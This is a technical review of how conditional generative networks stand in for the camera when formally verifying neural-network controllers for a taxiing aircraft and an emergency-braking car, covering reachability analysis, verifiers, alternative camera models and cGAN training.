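# Conditional generative models as surrogates for camera perception when verifying vision-based control systems

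## The control loop, the two test vehicles and what verification proves

A vision-based control system is a vehicle or robot that steers or brakes based on camera images. A neural network turns each image into a command, the command changes the vehicle's motion, and the camera takes the next image from a slightly different place. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that the vehicle stays out of danger from every starting position in some range. The proof requires a description of the images the camera may produce at each position, but no formula describes them. Since 2021, researchers have therefore tried replacing the camera with a second neural network, a conditional generative model that produces plausible images for a given vehicle position. The proof then applies to the vehicle when it is controlled using these generated images.

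Katz, Corso and colleagues proposed the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) and applied it to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Cai, Fan and Bak tightened the computation in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025) and added a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tried a different kind of image generator on both vehicles in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

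### The closed loop

The state *s* is the short list of physical quantities that describe the vehicle, such as its distance to an obstacle and its speed. Everything else that changes the picture (light, weather, skid marks on the tarmac) belongs to the environment, written *ω*. State and environment together determine the observation *o*, the camera image at one time step, through the camera map *h*. The controller *π* turns the observation into a command *u*, and the dynamics *f* turn state and command into the next state *s′*:

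o = h(s, ω),  u = π(o),  s′ = f(s, u)

Substituting each equation into the next gives one step of the closed loop:

s′ = f(s, π(h(s, ω)))

Engineers know *f* from mechanics and *π* from the weights of the trained network. They have no formula for *h*.

In the control loop, each error affects later ones. A poor steering command moves the aircraft to a place where the next image looks different, and the controller's error there may be larger or smaller. Checking that the network responds correctly to one image, or to small changes in it, therefore doesn't show where a vehicle will end up after many images.

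### Aircraft taxiing

The forerunner of the taxiing problem is TaxiNet, a Boeing system described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway's direction. A handwritten rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built a small system of the same type for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The camera takes one image per second. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to grey and shrinks it from 200×360 pixels to 8×16. Each of the 128 resulting pixels is the average of the 16 brightest pixels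 in its block, which preserves the thin painted lines.

The state has two components, the crosstrack position *p* (metres to one side of the centreline) and the heading error *θ*. Katz and colleagues give the steering angle as

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where the hats mark the network's estimates. The coefficients fit angles in degrees: for an aircraft 10 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the law gives −7.4 degrees, a reasonable steering angle, whereas −7.4 radians would be more than a full turn. The aircraft then moves according to

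p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

with a taxi speed *v* of 5 m/s and a distance *L* of 5 m between front and back wheels. In the version that Cai and colleagues use, the time step Δt is 0.05 seconds, while the controller issues a new steering angle only once per second and holds it for the twenty steps in between.

Suppose the aircraft is 4 m off the centreline, its nose points 5 degrees further outwards, and the network estimates both values perfectly. The control law gives a steering angle of −5.16 degrees. Over the next second the heading error falls by about 5.2 degrees, leaving the nose pointing almost straight down the runway, but the aircraft drifts another 0.2 m outwards. It begins to come back only with the next command. An aircraft that starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards can therefore cross the edge even if the network's estimates are perfect.

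The runway edges lie at *p* = ±10 m, and crossing one counts as failure. Katz and colleagues set out to prove two properties, that the aircraft stays on the runway and that the controller brings it near the centre.

### Emergency braking

In the second benchmark, a car approaches a stationary vehicle and has to stop before reaching it. The state is the distance *d* to that vehicle and the car's speed *v*. A forward-facing camera in the driving simulator CARLA supplies 32×32-pixel images, in grey and colour versions, and the controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds (20 Hz). A perception network estimates the distance from the image. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), turns the estimated distance and the true speed into a braking command *u* between 0 and 1. Perception errors therefore affect only the distance the controller receives,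 not the speed.

Akinwande and colleagues read the physical constants of the car out of the released model. In their units the dynamics are

d′ = d − v δ

v′ = v − (2.53 + 5.40 u) δ

with δ = 0.05 s. The car slows by 2.53 m/s² even when the command is zero, and by 7.93 m/s² at full braking. Cai and colleagues print the deceleration as 0.009*u* + 0.0042, which agrees with these constants if one reads it as the change per step in a speed measured as a fraction of 30 m/s.

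From 20 m/s the car needs about 25 m to stop at full braking and 79 m with a command of zero. The controller's commands matter between those two distances. The benchmark covers all starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. In a little under a third of these starts, the car is closer than its full-braking distance, so no controller could prevent a collision. An unsafe region of that size on a map of results is therefore due to the limits of the brakes and provides little evidence about vision.

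### What test drives leave open

The usual way to gain confidence in such a controller is to run it many times. Julian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of the taxiing aircraft under each of four cloud conditions, starting from random positions up to 5 m off the centreline and random headings up to 20 degrees. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline, and 1.02 m in the worst of the 400 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, 400 successes out of 400 give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.75 per cent for further runs drawn in the same way.

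They then searched for failures directly. At each step, a program computed the small change to the image that would shift the steering command most, and a search procedure chose the direction of the shift. When each pixel could change by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps. With a limit of 0.027, the search found no failure. Random disturbances were less effective. Even with a limit of 0.035, applying the worst of 5,000 random samples at every step never pushed the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline. The failures occurred because the network was easiest to mislead where the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes.

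These disturbances show that 400 successful runs can all miss a nearby failure. They were chosen pixel by pixel to do harm, so they do not show that the aircraft would leave the taxiway on an ordinary cloudy day. The search at 0.027 found no failure, but this does not prove that the aircraft is safe there, because a better search might have found one.

A safety proof, by contrast, covers an infinite set of starting states, for instance every position within 10 m of the centreline combined with every heading within 10 degrees. It shows that the system cannot fail up to a stated time from any of these states, in any environment that the model allows at each step. The claim is not probabilistic, and a single counterexample would refute it.

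### Reachable sets and cells

The proof works with sets of states instead of single trajectories. The reachable set *R*ₖ contains every state the system can be in after *k* steps. *R*₀ is the set of starting states, and each later set follows from the one before:

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(s, π(h(s, ω))) : s in Rₖ, ω any allowed environment }

The system is safe up to step *T* if none of the sets *R*₀ to *R*_T contains an unsafe state, such as a position beyond the runway's edge. For the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues set *T* to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. That is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to come to rest with the braking command at zero, so by then every trajectory has ended in a stop or a collision.

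Exact reachable sets have awkward curved shapes and are rarely feasible to compute. Verification therefore uses an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the overapproximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set.

A common way to get simple sets is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and track cells instead of points. The taxiing grid has 128×128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. The braking grid has 100×100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

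One braking cell covers distances from 30 to 30.6 m and speeds from 9.9 to 10.2 m/s. If the braking command is known to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 everywhere in this cell, then after one step the distance lies between 29.49 and 30.11 m and the speed between 9.67 and 10.02 m/s. This box overlaps four cells, and the analysis has to carry all four forward. One of them is the starting cell, so the computed set does not rule out that the car is still there. The true reachable set is smaller than the box, and the box is much smaller than the four cells. Both overestimates leave the proof valid, but they grow with every step.

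### What a neural network verifier does

The example assumed bounds on the braking command. A neural network verifier is a program that computes such bounds. It takes a box of inputs to a network and returns bounds that the outputs are guaranteed to respect. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), treats the basic problem as a yes-or-no question of whether every input in a set *X* leads to an output in a set *Y*. Repeating the question with slightly different limits on the output narrows down the largest and smallest possible commands.

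A simple example is a network with one input *x* and output ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*), where ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. For *x* between 0 and 1, the output is always 1. A verifier that tracks only intervals calculates that the first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*. Cutting the input range in half and bounding each half separately narrows the result to between 0.5 and 1.5. A tool that tracks the expressions *x* + 1 and *x* instead of only their intervals gets the exact answer without splitting. Modern verifiers both propagate linear expressions through the layers and split the problem where the bounds are still too loose.

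Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete verifier, in addition, never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Many tools give up completeness for speed, and complete ones may run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that this annual contest for verifiers awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for no answer, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which Cai and colleagues had used for the braking car, ranked first of thirteen tools.

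Almost all of this work assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software library that computes them.

### Inconclusive and unsafe

When an overapproximation touches the unsafe states, either the vehicle can really reach them or only the surplus part of the computed set does. The analysis cannot distinguish these cases, so the result for the starting cell is "inconclusive". Katz and colleagues sort the cells of the taxiing grid into guaranteed safe and inconclusive. They also call the inconclusive cells on the runway "failure states", because the aircraft is near the edge there with its nose pointing outwards and probably has too little time to turn back. The mechanics make that judgement plausible, but the overapproximation alone does not prove it.

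Showing that a cell is unsafe requires one starting state in the cell and one sequence of images that together lead to a collision. Simulation is good at finding such cases. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each braking cell and marked a cell as unsafe if any of them ended in a crash, even though other starting states in the cell might be safe. Their analysis left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells inconclusive. Akinwande and colleagues later used the same generator and more computation to prove all but one of those cells safe, so an inconclusive result here did not mean that a cell was probably dangerous.

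### A generator in front of the controller

This analysis needs bounds on the command for each cell of states, and no verifier can compute them with a real camera in the loop, because *h* is missing. Treating the pixels as the inputs does not help, because a grid over 128 pixel values is far too large to work through and someone would still have to specify which pixel patterns count as pictures of a runway. Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator *g* that takes the state and a few latent variables *z* and outputs an image. The latent variables stand in for the environment by varying the image while the state stays fixed. The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two networks can be joined into one ordinary neural network, π(g(s, z)), with very few inputs. Taxiing has four inputs (*p*, *θ* and two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels, and braking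 has six (distance, speed and four latent variables) instead of 1,024 grey pixels and the speed. A verifier can take a cell of states and a range for each latent variable and bound the command directly. A learned model used this way is called a perception surrogate, and the loop of dynamics, controller and surrogate is called the surrogate system. Any guarantee from the analysis applies to that system, and so to the images that the generator can produce.

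## Why the camera image cannot be computed from the state

Perspective is the only part of the camera map *h* with a simple formula. A point that lies a distance *X* to one side of the camera's axis and a distance *Z* ahead appears *fX/Z* from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length. Given the aircraft's position and a survey of the runway, engineers can work out where each painted line falls in the image, but not how bright each pixel will be, because brightness depends on things missing from both the state and the survey.

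### What goes into an image

Paint wears off, tyres leave rubber on it, and rain makes the tarmac darker and shinier. The sun's position determines where shadows fall, including the aircraft's own. Fog weakens the contrast of distant markings, and a parked vehicle hides some of them. The camera's lens bends straight lines slightly and collects dirt, and its sensor adds random noise. Automatic exposure adjusts the whole image, so a bright cloud at the edge can darken the paint in the middle. Software then processes the image. In the taxiing system of Katz and colleagues, it shifts each image to an average pixel value of 0.5, which cancels a uniform brightening but not a shadow across one side of the runway.

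Computer graphics has good approximate formulas for most of these effects, but nobody has the values to put into them. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) write the image as a function of the state and environmental parameters, such as lighting and road surface. They point out that engineers may not know all the parameters of a real system, that the parameters may change during a run, and that their precise effect on the image is unknown. They conclude that it makes no sense to try to prove anything mathematically about this function.

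Some of the missing information is about the vehicle itself. The taxiing state omits the aircraft's distance along the runway, so two images taken a few metres apart at the same state can differ because one shows a centreline dash and the other shows the gap between dashes. Adding this distance to the state would remove the ambiguity, but dividing a 200 m stretch into 17 cm steps would increase the grid from 16,384 cells to about 19 million. The state would still not include the skid marks or the weather.

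### One state, many images

Each state therefore corresponds to a set of images:

H(s) = { h(s, ω) : ω any allowed environment }

For the braking car, one would like to prove that the perception network estimates about five metres for every image in *H*(5 m). Cai and colleagues use this example to show where formal specification fails. A person understands the phrase "all images with a car five metres ahead", but it is not a mathematical statement. There are 256¹⁰²⁴ possible grey images of 32×32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A proof would need a written rule that picks out the images that show a car at five metres. A perception network is such a rule, but its correctness is in doubt.

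In thick enough fog, the camera produces the same grey image at five metres as at fifty, so *H*(5 m) and *H*(50 m) overlap. A controller that receives the same image and the same speed in both cases has to issue the same command, and no single command suits both distances. A useful proof must therefore exclude such fog from the allowed conditions, and someone has to decide how thick is too thick.

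In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied the taxiing aircraft with continuously updated steering. They found no established method for modelling the range of real images mathematically, so, like Cai and colleagues, they replaced the camera with the trained generator. The generator's images for a given state form a precisely defined set, but that set may differ from *H*(*s*).

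### Perturbing the pixels of a recorded image

Much of the research on neural network verification uses a simpler set. It starts from a recorded image *o* and allows every pixel to change by at most *ε*:

B(o, ε) = { o′ : |o′ᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

This set, called a ball around the image, is a reasonable model of bounded sensor noise, which affects each pixel separately. Katz and colleagues object that it misses meaningful changes in the scene, such as different lighting or skid marks.

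Making the ball larger does not help. Suppose a centreline dash has a pixel value of 0.8 and the tarmac around it 0.4. The ball includes the same view without the dash only if *ε* is at least 0.4. A ball of that size also contains an image in which the dash has moved three pixels to the left, which is roughly what the camera would record from another position. A controller that follows the line should respond differently to that image, so the range of commands over the ball will be wide even for an excellent controller.

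Shadows cause a similar problem. A shadow that darkens half of the 128 pixels by 0.1 changes those pixels together. The ball with *ε* = 0.1 contains the shadowed image, but it also contains every image in which the pixels change independently by up to 0.1. Julian and colleagues steered the simulated aircraft off the taxiway with independent changes of only 0.028. Because the ball includes those changes, a verifier using it could not prove this controller safe, even if the controller handled every real shadow.

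### Why a simulator is not enough

The driving and flight simulators behind the two benchmarks already model perspective, surfaces, light and some weather. But verification requires bounds on the command over a whole cell, which a simulator can't provide because it returns one image for one exact state and one choice of settings.

Sampling many points in the cell does not close this gap, because it gives no guarantee about the points between them. Closely spaced samples would be enough if the command had a known maximum rate of change. But in a rendered image, a small movement can make a pixel value jump by pushing the edge of an object into the next pixel or bringing a hidden object into view. Today's neural network verifiers also cannot analyse the simulator directly, because it is a large graphics program and they accept only networks built from a limited list of operations. Researchers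 have therefore either written much simpler renderers or developed new ways to bound the output of realistic ones.

### Exact models for simple scenes

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues describe the world as a set of coloured triangles seen through a pinhole camera, an idealised camera without a lens. Their method relies on a digital image having finitely many pixels. If the camera moves a very short distance, every corner of every triangle usually stays within the same pixel, and the image does not change. They call a set of positions with identical images an image-invariant region. The controller issues the same command throughout such a region, so running the network once covers infinitely many positions.

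The algorithm divides the starting region into image-invariant regions and moves each one according to its command. It checks for collisions along the way, then divides the result again and repeats. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A second version limits this growth by merging regions that lead to the same command.

Habeeb and colleagues tested both versions on a model of a road-following drone with 49×49-pixel colour images and three possible commands: left, straight and right. The scenes contained 16 to 286 triangles, and the drone had to fly 9.5 m without hitting anything. The version with merging reached a verdict in every scene. Its safety proofs took 3 to 40 minutes, and most covered a starting region of one cubic centimetre. In one of the most complex scenes, the constraint solver timed out on that volume, so the proof covers only a quarter of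 it.

The starting regions are so small because of the camera's dimensions. At a distance of 10 m, one pixel covers about 15 cm, so a corner can stay in its pixel while the drone moves up to 15 cm sideways. A hundred corners at that distance, each crossing a pixel boundary at a different drone position, divide those 15 cm into pieces that average 1.5 mm. More detail in the scene or more pixels in the camera make the pieces smaller. The method also assumes that the drone always faces the same way and that colours never change. If the light varied, positions in one region would no longer all produce the same image.

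*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) represents a pinhole camera as a neural network. The camera is on an aircraft approaching a runway and produces a black-and-white image of 16×16 pixels that shows only the runway's two edges. A ReLU network can only represent piecewise linear functions, so it cannot exactly represent the division by *Z* in the perspective formula. The method avoids this division by replacing position and pitch in the state with the image coordinates of the end points of the runway's edges. Deciding whether an edge crosses a given pixel then requires only sums, products with constants and comparisons of signs.

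The construction uses 68 ReLU units per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the whole image. Its weights are calculated from the camera's dimensions, without training. When joined to the controller, this network plays the same role as a trained generator. Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe it as equivalent to the pinhole camera, but a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from black to white, so an exact match also needs a threshold at the output.

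Verification took an average of 76 seconds per region, so all 4,096 regions of the grid would take about three and a half days. The accompanying search over the aircraft's possible movements covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or two seconds of flight. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that the method cannot include image noise and that the number of pixels directly affects how well it scales.

A newer model of this type reintroduces noise in a limited form. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) considers a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign made up of eight polygons. It derives the image from the geometry and trains a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a proven limit on the error. The limit holds as long as the whole object is visible and the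 real black-and-white image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise. In scenes with other objects, a detector and a filter first isolate the target. The noise condition may be easy to meet for a road sign with sharp edges, but whether it holds in rain or low sun depends on the real camera map and cannot be determined from the geometry.

### Bounding every image of a realistic scene

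Gaussian splatting builds far more realistic scenes from photographs. A scene consists of many soft, three-dimensional blobs, each a Gaussian (a bell-shaped density) with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To render an image, software projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends their colours, with nearer blobs covering those behind. Training adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the photographs.

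*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes the lowest and highest possible colour of each pixel across all images that a camera could take of such a scene from a continuous range of positions and orientations. Existing verifiers can bound most of the rendering operations, but not the sorting of the blobs by depth. When the camera's position is uncertain, so is the order, and a careless bound may count several blobs as the frontmost one at once. *Abstract Rendering* replaces the sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs, which gives the same image for a fixed camera and tighter bounds for a range of poses.

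The program handled scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians. In most tests it ran between 2 and 14 times as fast as the only earlier method of this kind, which works on scenes made of triangles and allows the camera to move but not to turn. In one city scene rendered at 49×49 pixels, it took 105 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for the earlier method. For larger camera movements, however, its average bounds were looser than the earlier method's.

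A later paper with the same main title, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), extends the method to scenes with up to a million Gaussians and to neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a neural network. Bounding a 72×72-pixel image of a tree-lined road while the camera moved through 2 m took about four minutes. The gap between a pixel's lower and upper colour bounds averaged 0.27, compared with 0.06 among sampled images. The largest gap was 1.73, the distance from pure black to pure white when each of the three colour channels runs from 0 to 1, so the bounds for at least one pixel contained no information.

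Ji and colleagues then passed the bounds to an image classifier. They moved a virtual camera in a full circle around a model aeroplane and divided the circle into 62,832 slices, each covering about 4 mm of camera travel. The classifier was correct on all sampled images in 96 per cent of the slices, and the verifier could prove it correct in 74.5 per cent. For a truck, the figures were 72 and 32 per cent. The aeroplane test took 19 hours. Each cell of the taxiing grid is about 40 times as wide as one of these slices, and a closed-loop analysis has to bound the command in thousands of cells. Neither paper includes a closed-loop analysis, and both leave control systems to future work.

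Abstract rendering deals mainly with geometry, and its guarantees depend on the reconstructed scene matching reality. In the splat scenes, each Gaussian has one fixed colour from every direction, which rules out highlights that shift as the camera moves. Li and colleagues showed that the method can vary the scene as well as the camera by changing the redness of two trees, moving the trees by up to a metre and altering their opacity. The method could handle a general tint in the same way. Moving shadows or a wet runway would require a formula linking the weather to the colour of each Gaussian, and fog, lens dirt and sensor noise would need models of their own. The pixel bounds are also independent of one another, so the resulting set contains many images that no camera pose would produce, a milder form of the problem with the ball of pixel changes.

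### Modelling the estimate instead of the image

Both benchmark controllers calculate the command from estimates, so we can leave the image out of the analysis if we know how wrong those estimates may be.

In the earlier taxiing example, with the aircraft 4 m from the centreline and its nose pointing 5 degrees outwards, perfect estimates gave a steering angle of −5.16 degrees. If the estimated position is wrong by up to 0.5 m and the estimated heading by up to 1 degree, the steering angle differs from that value by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.81 degrees. One second later, the nose points somewhere between 1 degree inwards and 0.6 degrees outwards. The calculation uses neither pixels nor a neural network, but its result is reliable only if the two error limits are correct.

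Hsieh and colleagues choose such limits by working backwards from the safety conditions. They run the perception network on simulated images and, for each part of the state space, fit a linear rule that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true value. They then use program-analysis tools to find which estimates would lead the controller to break a safety condition. The allowed set is the largest set around the typical estimate that contains none of these unsafe estimates. The vehicle is therefore safe if every estimate is in this set.

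Hsieh and colleagues checked separately, by sampling, whether the network's estimates fall within the allowed sets. They tested a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of maize. In some parts of the state space, the allowed sets matched the estimates poorly. With finer sets, a narrower range of environments and a different safety condition, the match could exceed 90 per cent. That is still far from a guarantee, because if each estimate independently had a 90 per cent chance of falling within its set, the first 20 would all do so in only 12 per cent of runs. An estimate outside its set need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers that run.

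Astorga and colleagues developed this idea further in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). A perception contract states which errors in the estimate the controller can tolerate without leaving its safe region, and their algorithms learn such contracts from a finite set of images. They prove that the system is safe if the network meets the contract, but the claim that the network meets it rests on data, which is why Santa Cruz and colleagues describe the guarantees of contract methods as probabilistic.

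*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) uses a probabilistic model in a case study of an aircraft taxiing system. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network confuses one range of positions or headings with another, measured on a set of representative images. The analysis then gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, with confidence intervals to account for the limited data. This probability may be more useful than an inconclusive proof attempt, but it depends on how errors at successive steps are related. Suppose the network misreads one image in 20. Five misreadings in a row have a probability of one in 3.2 million if the errors are independent, but they may occur almost every time the aircraft crosses a long shadow if the shadow causes them.

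A clear advantage of modelling estimate error is that it scales to large perception systems. The lane-keeping car of Hsieh and colleagues uses 512×256-pixel colour images, a large network and a curve-fitting program, and the verifier does not have to analyse any of them. But the model describes the errors of only one perception network, so retraining that network means measuring its errors again. A controller that turns images directly into commands has no intermediate estimate to model, although one could measure its commands in the same way.

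An image generator lets the verifier use the controller's actual weights to bound the controller's response to every image in a continuous set, including images that nobody sampled. The same generator can work with a second controller that takes the same kind of image. But the generator has to produce complete images, including details that the controller may ignore, and the generator and controller must both be small enough for the verifier.

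## Training a conditional generator to stand in for the camera

To build a perception surrogate, engineers record images in a simulator and the exact state at which the camera took each one. They then train a generator on these pairs with the help of a second network. If the generator is too complex for a verifier, they train a smaller network to imitate it. Katz and colleagues developed this sequence for the taxiing aircraft, and later groups have kept most of it.

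### Recording states and images

The taxiing images come from X-Plane's model of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 random states, with positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees to either side, and recorded one image at each. They shrank the images to the 8×16 greyscale format the controller uses, so the generator needs to produce only 128 numbers.

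The verification grid covers the same range of states with 16,384 cells. If 10,000 states fall on it at random, about 8,900 cells will contain no training image. Practically no state will occur twice, so the data include no direct example of two different images at one state. The generator has to learn how images vary at one state from images taken at neighbouring states. If an image taken at 2.0 m shows a centreline dash and one taken at 2.1 m shows a gap, both views are probably possible at either position.

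### Training against a discriminator

A network trained to predict the image from the state, with a penalty for each wrong pixel, can produce images that the camera never records. If half of the images near a state show a dash and half show a gap, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a half-bright smear. Akinwande and colleagues later made pixel-by-pixel training work by recording the cause of the variation, such as the height of the sun, with each image. The 10,000 taxiing images are labeled only with positions and headings, not with such causes.

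A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) replaces the pixel comparison with a learned one. It consists of two networks that train at the same time. The generator *G* takes a state *s* and a latent vector *z* of random numbers and outputs an image. The discriminator *D* takes an image *o* and a state *s* and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that *o* is a real image recorded at *s*. In their usual form, the two loss functions are

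L_D = −E[log D(o, s)] − E[log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))]

L_G = E[log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))]

where E stands for an average, over recorded pairs in the first term and over random states and latent vectors in the others. Training adjusts each network to make its own loss small. The discriminator's loss rewards high scores for real images and low scores for generated ones. The generator's loss rewards images that receive high scores.

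Suppose the discriminator scores a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The discriminator's loss is then 0.33, and the generator's is −0.22. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.5, the generator's loss falls to −0.69 and the discriminator's rises to 0.80. If the generated images had the same distribution as the real ones at every state, no discriminator could do better than to output 0.5 every time.

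Katz and colleagues print the discriminator's loss differently, as log(1 − D) for real images plus log D for generated ones. Minimizing this loss pushes the scores in the same directions as the form above, but it has no lower limit, so a discriminator could reduce it indefinitely by scoring every image closer and closer to 1. Akinwande and colleagues used the form above, binary cross-entropy, when they retrained the generator from the released code.

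The discriminator *D* needs the state as well as the image. If it received only the image, the generator could ignore the state and still score well with any realistic runway picture. Given both, *D* can learn to reject a realistic view from 5 m left of the centreline when the stated position is 5 m to the right.

The taxiing generator has two latent variables, which Katz and colleagues drew at random between −1 and 1 during training. They intended these to capture whatever changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as how much of a dash is visible, but neither loss function enforces this. One layer expands the latent variables into 32 numbers, and another expands the state into 992. Convolutional layers, which each apply the same small filter at every position of a grid, then turn these numbers into an image. The discriminator expands the state into an 8×16 grid and stacks it on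 the image like a second colour channel.

Adversarial training is often unstable because each network's objective changes as the other learns. Katz and colleagues therefore used spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can respond to its input, and added a penalty that keeps the generator's weight matrices close to orthogonal. They trained for 750 passes through the data.

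### Shrinking the generator

The resulting generator produced good images, but most verification tools at the time accepted only fully connected networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. The generator was also large, with 2.76 million parameters by Akinwande and colleagues' count. Katz and colleagues replaced it with a fully connected network *g* that has four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and about 232,000 parameters, a twelfth as many. They chose a size large enough for realistic images and small enough for their verifier. They could leave the discriminator unchanged because verification does not use it.

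They tried two ways of training the small network. The first, distillation, trains it to copy the large one. The loss function is

(1/N) Σ ‖G(sᵢ, zᵢ) − g(sᵢ, zᵢ)‖₁ − λ D(g(sᵢ, zᵢ), sᵢ)

for *N* random combinations of state and latent vector. The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' pixels, so it rewards an exact copy. The second rewards images that the discriminator scores as real. A coarse search gave the best results with λ = 0.007. Taken literally, this makes the second term worth at most 0.007, as much as a total difference of 0.007 spread over all 128 pixels, so the copying term dominates.

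Comparing pixels works here because each of the large generator's images comes with a known latent vector *z*, which the small network also receives as input. One value of *z* gives a dash and another gives a gap, so the small network can learn to reproduce both views instead of averaging them into a smear, as it would have with the recorded images. The large generator can also produce an image for any state, so the supply of training images is unlimited.

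The second way was to train the small network adversarially instead of by distillation, starting with the discriminator from the first round of training. The distilled network closely matched real images with and without dashes, but the adversarially trained one, which had the same architecture, appeared to produce only views from between the dashes. Katz and colleagues used the distilled network for all their proofs.

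Distillation seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On held-out taxiing images, Akinwande and colleagues measured a typical pixel error of 0.0407 for the small distilled network and 0.0414 for a retrained convolutional generator, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison slightly favours the distilled network, because the generator it was distilled from had been trained on those images. It also uses only the image at the centre of the latent range, so it doesn't measure variety in the generated images.

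### Mode collapse

The adversarially trained network's failure is an example of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. The generator's loss scores each image separately, with no term for variety, so a generator can achieve a low loss, at least for a time, by turning every latent vector into the same convincing picture of a gap.

In theory, the discriminator corrects this. Suppose that half of the real images at some state show a dash and half show a gap, while the generator produces only gaps. Gap images are then twice as common among the generated images as among the real ones, so a perfectly trained discriminator gives them a score of 1/3. It would give a dash a score of 1, because every dash it has received was real, so producing dashes would raise the generator's score. But training changes the generator in small steps, and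 between gaps and dashes it would have to produce faint, half-drawn dashes that appear in no real image. The discriminator gives those low scores, so the generator can remain stuck on gaps. If the discriminator has stopped changing, then even in theory the generator scores best by producing only the highest-scoring image.

Mode collapse is a particular problem in verification because it makes proofs easier. Fewer kinds of image usually mean a narrower range of steering commands and smaller reachable sets, so a verifier may report more safe cells with a worse generator. In the taxiing case, the generator happened to keep producing the difficult images, those from the gaps between dashes, where Julian and colleagues had found the controller easiest to mislead. If it had produced only images with dashes, the proof would have left out the difficult views.

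### Generators for braking and lane keeping

Cai and colleagues skipped the shrinking step because their verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts convolutional layers and could analyse the trained generator directly. For the braking car, the generator takes the distance to the obstacle and four latent variables. It does not need the speed because a single image doesn't show it. Four layers of transposed convolution, which spread each value over a larger area, enlarge a 2×2 grid of features into a grey image of 32×32 pixels.

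Their second generator produces colour images of the same size and includes self-attention. A convolution combines nearby values, whereas self-attention computes each position from a weighted average over the whole image, with weights derived from the image's own features. This helps keep distant parts of a scene consistent. The colour image has 3,072 values, 24 times as many as a taxiing image. Together, this generator and its controller have 22 convolutional and two self-attention layers, compared with eight convolutional layers in the grey version. Cai and colleagues describe their work as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers. For comparison, networks in a 2023 competition for verifying neural network control systems generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers.

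Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, returned to the two-stage method. They trained one generator on 20,000 state-image pairs of an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane and another on 20,000 pairs of a car following a lane in CARLA, and later fine-tuned the second on photographs of a model town. The CARLA images come from several virtual towns and a range of environmental conditions, so they vary much more than images from 200 m of runway. Ma and colleagues therefore used ten latent variables, meant to cover lighting, road texture and other surroundings. They trained a convolutional cGAN and distilled it with the same kind of loss as Katz and colleagues, which combines a pixel difference with a score from the discriminator.

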